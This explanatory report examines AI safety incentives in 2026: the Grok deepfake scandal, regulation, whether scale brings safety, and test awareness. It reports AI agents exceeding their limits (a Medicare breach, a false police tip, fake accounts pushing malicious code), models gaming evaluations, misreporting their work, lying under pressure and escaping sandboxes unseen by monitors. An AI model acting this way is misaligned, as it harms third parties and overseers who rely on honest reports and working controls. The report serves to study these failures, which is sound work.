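The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made in less than two weeks. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualized, which implies about 3 million in total. The New York Times (2026) estimated a more conservative 1.8 million, counting only images of women.

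The CCDH also estimated that about 23,000 of the sexualized images showed children. This estimate is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could have moved it by a fifth in either direction. Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images, but the CCDH counted a broader category that included pictures of people in underwear or bikinis.

This was mainly a failure of safeguards. Grok did what its users asked, so more alignment research might not have helped unless xAI had wanted Grok to refuse. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that the company removed safeguards or never built them.

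xAI's early response was to limit some image features on X to paying users. In mid-January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing real people into revealing clothing. The block covered all users, but only in places where such images are illegal, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. It didn't solve the problem. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that WIRED had found dozens of sexual deepfakes still accessible on Grok's own website, and that guides to getting round the restrictions were publicly available. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before suing the company in November.

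### What regulators have done

Indonesia and Malaysia acted fastest. ICT Business' *UK Opens Probe into X and Grok* reports that both banned Grok in January, but they lifted their bans within weeks.

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that nine months later Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not issued a provisional finding. It had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that let some unverified accounts see pornography. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to block a site.

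A blocking order would damage X's competitive position far more than a fine, but it is hard to get. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026) explains that the regulator can begin the court process only while a breach is continuing. A company that fixes the fault quickly enough can therefore avoid a blocking order, though it may still be fined. Griffiths suggested letting Ofcom apply for an order pre-emptively and giving it a new power to demand urgent action without going to court.

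The European Union has been no quicker. On 26 January, the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. The case was still undecided on 3 December. According to Vergnolle, X had filed three annual risk reports without assessing Grok, and one of them described the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that the EU did fine X €120 million in late 2025, but for earlier breaches, and that it accepted X's proposed remedies in July.

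In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January. The attorneys general of 35 states and other jurisdictions sent xAI a letter telling it to remove the existing images and to let users decide whether Grok could edit their posts, according to the D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood*. Minnesota has since banned services that make such images, with fines of $500,000 per violation. In September, a federal judge refused xAI's request to block the law, even though the US Justice Department had sided with the company, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) and Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

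An EU ban on such tools took effect in early December. The new laws are the scandal's most lasting result so far, but they also apply to xAI's rivals. They will affect xAI's relative position only if it was getting more business than its rivals from the images the laws prohibit.

### The lawsuits and what they could cost

Baltimore sued xAI in March under the city's consumer protection law (Insurance Journal, 2026). Women whose pictures Grok had altered brought a proposed class action, which a federal judge refused to pause or move to Texas (Law360, *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*). Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against the company.

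The two states accuse the company of more than carelessness. Virginia claims that Musk and his colleagues removed standard safeguards to win users for a "lagging product", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). If that is true, xAI used weak safeguards to compete. The company blames its users, saying in a statement that people had worked aggressively to get round its protections, which it had promptly tightened (Silverman, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*). It had sued one such user in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

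Neither state's case has been decided. Oregon law allows penalties of up to $25,000 for each willful violation, and Virginia law allows up to $2,500. Oregon wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic separately. A hundred violations there would cost the company at most $2.5 million, and it would take 40,000 to reach $1 billion. An order dictating how Grok's image tools must work might matter more to the company than the fines.

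SpaceX's accounts give a rough idea of how large a penalty would have to be to hurt the company. WIRED's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for lawsuits as of December 2025, partly because of Grok's images. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, reports more than $350 million in August, an amount that also covers privacy and patent disputes.

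| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reserve for lawsuits, December 2025 | $530 million |
| One month of Anthropic's rent for Colossus 1 | $1.25 billion |
| 10% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue | $1.87 billion |
| SpaceX's AI revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $7.6 billion |
| SpaceX's cash, 30 September 2026 | $51.3 billion |

Anthropic's rent would cover the reserve in less than two weeks. Ofcom's maximum fine would probably be well below $1.87 billion, because the limit depends on the revenue of the service it is investigating and most of SpaceX's business is unrelated to X.

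### Users, staff and investors

The scandal didn't noticeably drive people away. Sherwood News reported that Grok was the fifth most popular free app in Apple's store on 14 January. X had 550 million monthly users in March, up from 520 million in December, according to Social Media Today. In the first quarter, advertising sales fell by $100 million but subscription revenue rose by $177 million. Nobody can say how much of either change the images caused. Some of the extra subscriptions may have come from people paying for image features that xAI had just restricted.

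Business customers are harder to observe because a company that rejects a supplier rarely announces it. Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter. But Anthropic's rent alone would account for about half of that, and the total also includes Cursor, so Grok could have lost many corporate customers without this figure showing it.

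The US government nevertheless continued to work with xAI. The Defense Department had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. On 12 January 2026, the same day Ofcom opened its investigation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok onto its networks.

xAI may have lost more through its staff. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) describes a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who alleges that he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI was failing to put safety first. Kim says the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on the subject. These are one side's allegations, but if they are accurate, xAI got rid of someone who was warning it about safety three months before the image scandal began. Other staff have left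 xAI over safety, but departures alone don't show neglect. In February 2026, safety researchers also left OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings, as Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reported.

The images hardly deterred investors. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, while the images were still spreading. SpaceX warned investors that it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into the images, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery* (2026). It still went public on 12 June, the day after Bloomberg reported on Kim's lawsuit. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows that its cash more than doubled in the first nine months of the year, from $24.7 billion to $51.3 billion.

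Much of that money reflects confidence in rockets and satellites. The merger with SpaceX in February gave xAI a parent company that could absorb large losses. In the first quarter, the combined company lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). An independent developer with one product and a few months of cash might not have survived the same bans and lawsuits.

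The premise that neglecting safety brings no disabling penalty has held for xAI so far. The company released three stronger models between July and September, while the main investigations were still open. A lead at the frontier can last less than a month, while a regulator may need more than a year to reach a decision. A large fine in 2027 would come too late to affect those releases, though it could affect how xAI and its rivals weigh the risk next time.

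### Incidents at developers with large safety teams

Developers with large safety teams also had safety incidents in 2026, which suggests that neglect is not the main cause. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government didn't hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

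Anthropic had similar problems. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", Fortune reported. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which probably slowed some of its work.

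These incidents differ from the Grok scandal in both scale and kind. The agents exceeded their instructions, whereas Grok followed its users' instructions when it should have refused. Alignment research is meant to prevent failures like the Medicare breach and the false tip, so these incidents show that having a large safety team doesn't guarantee they won't happen. The teams may have prevented others, but nobody knows how many the companies would have had without them. Both companies kept their lead despite the incidents.

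It would be a mistake to rank developers by their published incidents. The number that reaches the public depends on how often a model misbehaves, how often the developer notices and how often it reports what it finds:

published incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share reported

Suppose a cautious lab, Birch, has 25 incidents of model misbehavior in a year. It detects 80% of them and reports all it detects, so the public learns of 20. Its careless rival, Alder, has 100 incidents, detects 10% of them and reports half of those, so the public learns of five. Alder looks four times safer than Birch, although it had four times as many incidents. If Birch improved its monitoring enough to catch every incident, its published total would rise to 25 and it would look even worse.

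When harm happens in public view, outsiders can count it without the developer's help. The CCDH could sample Grok's images because they were on a social network, while an agent that bypasses a control inside a company may leave evidence only in that company's logs. Counting entries in incident databases can also mislead, because entries can represent very different amounts of harm. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) is a single entry in a public incident monitor, prompted by SpaceX's own filing to investors. If a database gave the false police tip an entry too, one message that did little harm would count the same as millions of images.

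### When a safety position costs business

Developers can also lose business for insisting on safety. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the US military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other military contractors. Less than two months earlier, the same government had welcomed Grok during the image scandal. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

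The dispute concerned the permitted uses of a model, and a developer could do extensive alignment research without restricting how its models are used. Still, the dispute undermines the assumption that governments will reliably penalise the less careful company. Anthropic also kept its place at the frontier.

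## Whether larger models become safer by themselves

Neglecting safety research would be less risky for a developer if extra compute alone made its models behave better. The cleanest test would be to train several models with the same methods and data, vary only the compute, and measure how each one behaves. Frontier developers don't seem to have published such an experiment. Most of the evidence comes from comparing different releases, and a new release usually has newer data and safety training as well as more compute.

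### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Many harmful mistakes come from poor understanding, which more compute should improve. If someone asks a weak model to clear out old test files, it may misread the request and delete the wrong folder. A stronger model is more likely to work out which files the person meant, and to leave a backup alone even if nobody mentioned it. Models also learn what people value from the same text they learn chemistry from, so a larger model should be better at predicting what people would object to.

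The same abilities can make a model more dangerous when it pursues something its developer didn't intend. A model that programs better finds more loopholes, and one that understands people well can give them more convincing false explanations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, once misconfigured a cybersecurity test, making it impossible to solve. A weaker model would probably have just failed, but AISI reports that the model it was testing wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own testing systems.

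A model can predict what people want without acting on that prediction, as an incident in July 2026 illustrates. AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

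*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The model had the relevant knowledge, so it is hard to see how more knowledge would have stopped it. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

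Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also identifies causes that have little to do with ignorance: poor operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An earlier case is less clear. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes a researcher asking an early version of that model to stop one evaluation. The model shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Anthropic calls such behaviour reckless but makes no claim about the model's reasoning, so the model may have misjudged what its command would do.

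### Safety scores that follow capability

In 2024, researchers tested how far safety scores simply track capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) covers dozens of models. The researchers combined each model's results on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. A common measure for this is the rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same models:

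ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the orderings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3, 5 on a test of truthfulness. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 0.9, and the truthfulness test adds little information about these models beyond their capability scores. If the same models rank 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 on resistance to jailbreaks, the squared differences add up to 26 and ρ is −0.3.

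Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with both capability and training compute, including TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which asks for moral judgements. Resistance to jailbreaks showed no such close relationship. More capable models scored higher on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, where a higher score means a less safe model.

This pattern fits the distinction between knowing and acting. A model can do well on TruthfulQA by knowing more facts, and on ETHICS by predicting what most people would call wrong. Neither test gives it a reason to behave badly. *Safetywashing* is named for the risk that developers will present ordinary capability gains as safety progress. It proposes that safety research aim at goals that can be separated from general capability.

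If a larger model makes fewer errors of knowledge, such as repeating medical myths, its users are safer whether or not safety research caused the improvement. But the correlations can't establish that compute caused even these gains, because the developers with the largest models also tend to do more safety training.

Resistance to jailbreaks has improved since then. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's testers took to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still found a way past every system, and protection varied between companies. The announcement attributes the improvement to better safeguards, which a developer can add to a model of any size but can't get just by buying more chips.

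### Accuracy and honesty

Honesty is a harder test of the claim, because a model has to know the truth and also tell it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured the two separately. They first established a model's belief, meaning the answer it gives when nothing pushes it either way, and compared that belief with the facts to measure accuracy. They then pressured the model to state something false and measured honesty by checking whether its statement contradicted its belief.

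Suppose someone instructs two models to promote a travel company that advertises Sydney as Australia's capital. The first model answers Canberra when asked neutrally but tells customers Sydney under pressure, so it is accurate but dishonest. The second answers Sydney both times, so it is inaccurate but honest. An ordinary quiz would rank the first model higher without detecting that it lies under pressure.

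MASK has more than 1,500 examples covering the six kinds of pressure listed in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). In some, the model must continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. In others, it is given private facts and encouraged to tell the user something different, or it has a chance to stand by a false statement it made earlier.

Larger models were more accurate on the MASK benchmark but no more honest. This is the clearest evidence against the idea that models become safer as they grow, and it is stronger because the largest models mostly came from developers with alignment teams, whose work should have added to any benefit from size. Most frontier models also lied often under pressure, despite scoring well on existing truthfulness benchmarks.

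However, MASK partly measures obedience, because much of the pressure to lie comes from instructions, and more capable models follow instructions better. Training similarly made InstructGPT more toxic when it was asked to be. Better instruction-following could therefore cancel out some of the gain in honesty, but a developer that relied on scale would get both effects.

Larger training runs had left honesty unchanged, but Ren and colleagues improved it with a modest amount of targeted research. Their simple methods included representation engineering, which involves finding a pattern in the model's internal numbers that accompanies honest answers and strengthening it while the model generates text. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering* develops the same approach.

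Developers' own tests in 2026 also show that honesty can fall as capability rises. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than Anthropic's other recent models, and more often followed an operator's instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. On xAI's measure, lying under pressure nearly tripled between Grok 4.5 and the more capable Grok 4.6, though from a very low level. Some detail in training could have caused either change by accident, but honesty doesn't improve with every increase in capability.

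### Comparing one developer's models

A company builds its successive models with much of the same staff and methods, so if capability brought safety with it, each model should be safer than the last. Anthropic's results are mixed. Claude Sonnet 5 was more capable than earlier Sonnet models, but Anthropic rated its alignment risk as higher, though still very low.

Opus 5.5, released in September, was clearly better than Opus 5 at coding, mathematics and long professional tasks. On safety, Anthropic found that it did better in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in ones about surveillance and influence operations. As an agent without the usual production safeguards, it was the most likely of the models compared to help with legitimate security tasks and the least likely to refuse malicious requests. A single change that made it more willing to help could explain both results.

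The best case for scale is that Anthropic's Mythos model broke sandbox limits less often as it became more capable. In one test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what a model can reach, and checked whether the model used credentials or files from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Over the same five months, the public version of the model rose from 163 to 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement even over Mythos 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

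Size is a poor explanation for the drop. Opus 5.5 is in a cheaper class than Mythos, but its rate was 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2's. The two models with low rates came out within seven weeks of each other, so they probably share recent training methods. Mythos 5.2 also doesn't look much larger than its predecessor. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Mythos 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than Mythos 5.1 and costs less to use, although better chips or software could also explain that.

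Targeted training is more likely, but there is little public evidence for it. On 31 August, three weeks before it released Opus 5.5, Anthropic described the two alignment faults behind its incidents, so it was at least working on the problem. Its system card for Mythos 5.2 summarises the model's training, but *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found no meaningful difference between that summary and those in earlier cards. Outsiders therefore can't attribute the fall from 39% to 3.1% to any particular method.

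Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when they investigated the July incident. XenoSpectrum reports that the dispute is over whether the cause was improved training or awareness of being tested, and neither is a direct effect of size. Anthropic also doesn't assume that good conduct will carry over to larger models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its safety case, the possibility that models' abilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale".

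### Models that recognise a test

Any comparison of this kind may be unreliable if the models can tell they are being tested. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that when AISI tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

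The ability to detect safety tests has spread quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the lab Neo Research found it in Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chinese models had shown almost none of this ability a few months earlier but were close to American models by June.

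A little arithmetic shows why this matters. Let a be the share of test scenarios that a model recognises as tests, t its rate of misconduct when it recognises one, and u its rate when it takes the situation for real use. The test will then give

measured misconduct = a × t + (1 − a) × u

Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 40% of the time when it doesn't. A version that never recognises tests has a measured rate of 40%. If a later version recognises 96% of tests, its measured rate is 0.96 × 2% plus 0.04 × 40%, or about 3.5%. The measured rate has fallen more than tenfold, but both versions misbehave 40% of the time when customers use them.

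The closeness of these invented figures to Anthropic's 39% and 3.1% doesn't show that awareness explains the real drop. AISI's 96% comes from a different test and counts every run in which the model considered, however briefly, that it might be being tested. There is also some evidence against this explanation. Anthropic's automated audits use tools that examine a model's internal workings to judge whether awareness of a test influenced its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the results, which show such influence in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. If awareness were the main reason for low sandbox rates, Opus 5.5 should have done noticeably worse than Mythos 5.2, and it didn't.

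cheema's complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness affects its models but gives little idea of how much it changes their behaviour, or in which direction. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried to measure this in a small experiment. It used a task with an obvious shortcut that counted as cheating. In half of the comparison, a line at the start of the instructions told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

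| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Improvement | 23 points | 46 points |

Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 either way, so some of the improvement may be real. But the improvement looks twice as large when the models know they are being tested. peralice did the work in a couple of days and stresses that it is tentative, and the table covers only one task. The line might also have worked as a hint to behave well. Even so, it barely changed Fable 5.1's behaviour, which suggests that a test that was reasonably accurate for one model can be misleading for the next.

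peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a wider set of such tasks, where it cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. At first, many of the remaining cases looked like grading errors, because the model's account of its work was so plausible. On closer inspection, it had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the differences mattered. A grader who trusted the explanations would have recorded a lower rate of cheating.

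A model that thinks it is being tested can also behave worse. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 justified attacking real people partly by reasoning that they were simulated. A high rate of misconduct in an artificial test might therefore overstate how often a model would misbehave in a situation it believed was real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because the model can be wrong about that. Larger models tend to be better at spotting tests, so their good results deserve less trust.

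Developers can avoid part of this problem by watching what models do in real use, typically by having another AI system check their actions and written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that this monitoring is also becoming less reliable. One reason is that models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the test were limited to problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

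AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. This test measures ability, whereas Anthropic's 3.1% measures what the model did without being asked. A newer model that AISI didn't identify escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, so evasion doesn't improve with every release. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

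Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in their technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected. A developer that relied on scale for safety could therefore see fewer incidents with each new model partly because its monitors were missing more of them.

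## Whether years of research can be made up quickly

If extra compute doesn't make models safe, a developer that has skipped alignment research may need to catch up quickly. Training models on human comparisons took five years to go from a 2017 paper to a mass product. A developer starting today would need less time, because much of those five years went into finding out what works, and the results are now public. Other parts of the process are harder to shorten. Researchers needed models capable enough to show a given fault, tests that could detect it, and large numbers of people using the product in ways nobody had planned. They also gained experience that they never published.

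A latecomer can copy what others have published, or it can set AI systems to do new research faster than people could.

### What a newcomer can copy

Developers publish a good deal of their safety work, and a newcomer can use most of it free of charge.

| Published method | How it works | What the newcomer still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Human-feedback training | Raters' choices train a reward model, which scores the main model's answers | Raters, and a decision about what they should reward |
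| Written principles | The model learns to reason about a written policy before it answers | A policy that suits its own product |
| Classifiers | Small models screen requests and answers | Examples of current attacks, and regular retraining |
| Petri | An AI auditor invents scenarios and questions the model over several turns, and a judge model scores the result | Scenarios close to real use, and people who read the transcripts |
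| AuditBench | Models with deliberately hidden behaviours let auditors practise | Auditors |

Anthropic published AuditBench in March 2026, along with A3, an AI agent that fine-tunes a model to remove safety failures with very little human help.

xAI has used several of these methods. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which came out a month after the model, describes a written refusal policy that made Grok 4 turn down far more harmful requests when xAI put it in the model's standing instructions. The same card reports biology skills well above those of human experts, so the policy had a real job to do. By November, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company had added classifiers that screen requests about dangerous biology and chemistry. In April 2026, xAI wrote that it trained Grok 4.20 on examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, "similar in spirit" to a method that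 OpenAI researchers had published in 2024. For some subjects it also used techniques like those in a 2025 paper from OpenAI. Within ten months of launching a model with no safety report, xAI had safeguards of the same general kinds as its rivals.

However, a newcomer can't learn how its own model behaves from reading papers. Two developers can follow the same method and get models with different faults, so each has to run its own tests and work out what the results mean.

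Practical skill is also hard to copy. For example, training a model on grades for its private reasoning can teach it to write reasoning that looks good to the grader. Safety researchers have warned against this for years, yet *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists it among the mistakes Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic had also trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and left unrestricted agents unmonitored while they had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic made these mistakes despite having published so much on alignment, so reading its papers won't prevent them, though a newcomer can learn from the list.

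A developer also needs people who can stop a release. It can hire them quickly, but hiring them doesn't help unless its leaders are prepared to listen. Devin Kim says xAI fired him just before he was due to present his safety concerns. If that is true, better access to the literature wouldn't have helped.

### Grok 4.7's safeguards

Grok 4.7 is a good test of how quickly a developer can catch up on safeguards, because outsiders had found xAI's protections very weak only two months before. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and this one worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000. It also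 jailbroke Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300. Google does a great deal of safety research, so a shortage of research can't be the only cause of weak safeguards.

FAR.AI was optimistic about how quickly the weaker developers could improve. Every weakness it found involved a known type of attack that other companies were already defending against. But the strongest safeguards had taken their developers more than a year of steady investment.

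SpaceXAI announced on 21 September that Grok 4.7 had "an entirely new safeguard stack" and was the strongest model it had tested on refusals and resistance to jailbreaks. It claimed records on two tests, with Grok 4.7 scoring 62.4% on a biosafety benchmark from LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, and letting through only 3.3% of risky requests on HackerBench, a cybersecurity test.

The biology claim has some outside support, though for the previous model, Grok 4.6. LatchBio gave it a mix of routine research tasks and disguised dangerous ones. According to SpaceXAI, it was the only system to score above 50% both at refusing the dangerous tasks and at completing the routine ones. For instance, it would help neutralise a toxin but not redesign one. LatchBio found no loss of performance in ordinary biology and traced nearly all the refusals to the model's own reasoning, whereas other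 developers' models relied mostly on separate filters.

Grok 4.6's improvement most likely came from a change in training or instructions, since LatchBio found that earlier versions had done much worse and published the better result about three weeks after the model's release. LatchBio credits the model's intelligence, which would seem to support the idea that capable models are safer. The improvement was impressively fast but narrow, and even Grok 4.7's record of 62.4% is well short of perfect.

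HackerBench is xAI's own benchmark, and its results are hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's. On the previous version, SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 complied with 7.8% of harmful or borderline requests and GPT-5.6 Sol with 35.7%. Yet FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5's cybersecurity safeguards for only $24 and couldn't break GPT-5.6 Sol's. This may be partly because the companies disagree about which borderline requests a model should refuse. A model can also refuse most plainly worded requests but comply with cleverly disguised ones.

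An average can hide such a weakness. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 jailbreaks and only one works, but it works every time. The model complies in 0.1% of cases, yet an attacker who finds that jailbreak can get any information the model can provide. xAI reported that Grok 4.5 complied with 0.73% of its standard jailbreaks, which is compatible with a universal jailbreak for $58. The figure fell to 0.04% for Grok 4.6, but compliance on StrongREJECT, a public test, rose from 1.5% to 3.9%.

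No outside group seems to have published an attack on Grok 4.7 comparable to FAR.AI's, so it is unclear whether the new safeguards would survive one. If they did, xAI would have taken a couple of months to make up more than a year of other companies' work on safeguards.

It would not have caught up on alignment. A model's refusal to help a criminal is weak evidence of how it behaves when working alone on a legitimate task. The chapter on the model's behaviour in the Grok 4.6 card contains only two tests, one for lying under pressure and one for agreeing with a user who is wrong. Neither covers whether the model gets round restrictions, as models did in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026.

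### How AI systems do alignment research

Copying gives a developer only the methods that others have already found. To get beyond them quickly, the developer would have to automate the research. OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to this approach in 2023.

The clearest public demonstration is Anthropic's trial with nine copies of Claude. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the strong model a weak teacher because people may eventually have to supervise systems cleverer than themselves. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

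PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 64.6% has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97. In the actual experiment, the two human researchers reached 0.23 by adjusting four known methods, and the agents reached 0.97.

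Each agent worked in its own sandbox and repeated the same cycle. It read what the other agents had posted on a shared forum, thought of a method, wrote the code and trained the student, a model with 4 billion parameters that took less than two hours to train. It then sent the student's predictions to a server that held the correct answers, got back a score, and posted its findings. The researchers started each agent off in a vaguely different direction, because otherwise the agents soon converged on similar ideas. Giving them a fixed workflow made them perform worse.

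The agents got better results than the humans, but at about the same cost. Together they worked 800 hours at $22 an hour, for a total of about $18,000. If the two humans each worked eight hours a day for seven days, their 112 hours would have cost $16,800 at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid researchers in a later study. The agents' total includes computing, while the estimate for the humans doesn't.

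The methods had mixed results elsewhere. When Anthropic tried the best one on new kinds of task, it scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. Another did well in mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues adapted a leading method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, and gained half a point, which could have been noise. They suspected that they had adapted it badly, but also noted that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

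The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to pick it, which made the teacher irrelevant. Others changed one prediction at a time and used the changes in the score to work out the hidden answers. The team caught and disqualified these entries. Anthropic stressed that it had picked a problem unusually well suited to automation, because success could be measured by a single number.

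### Ten known failures

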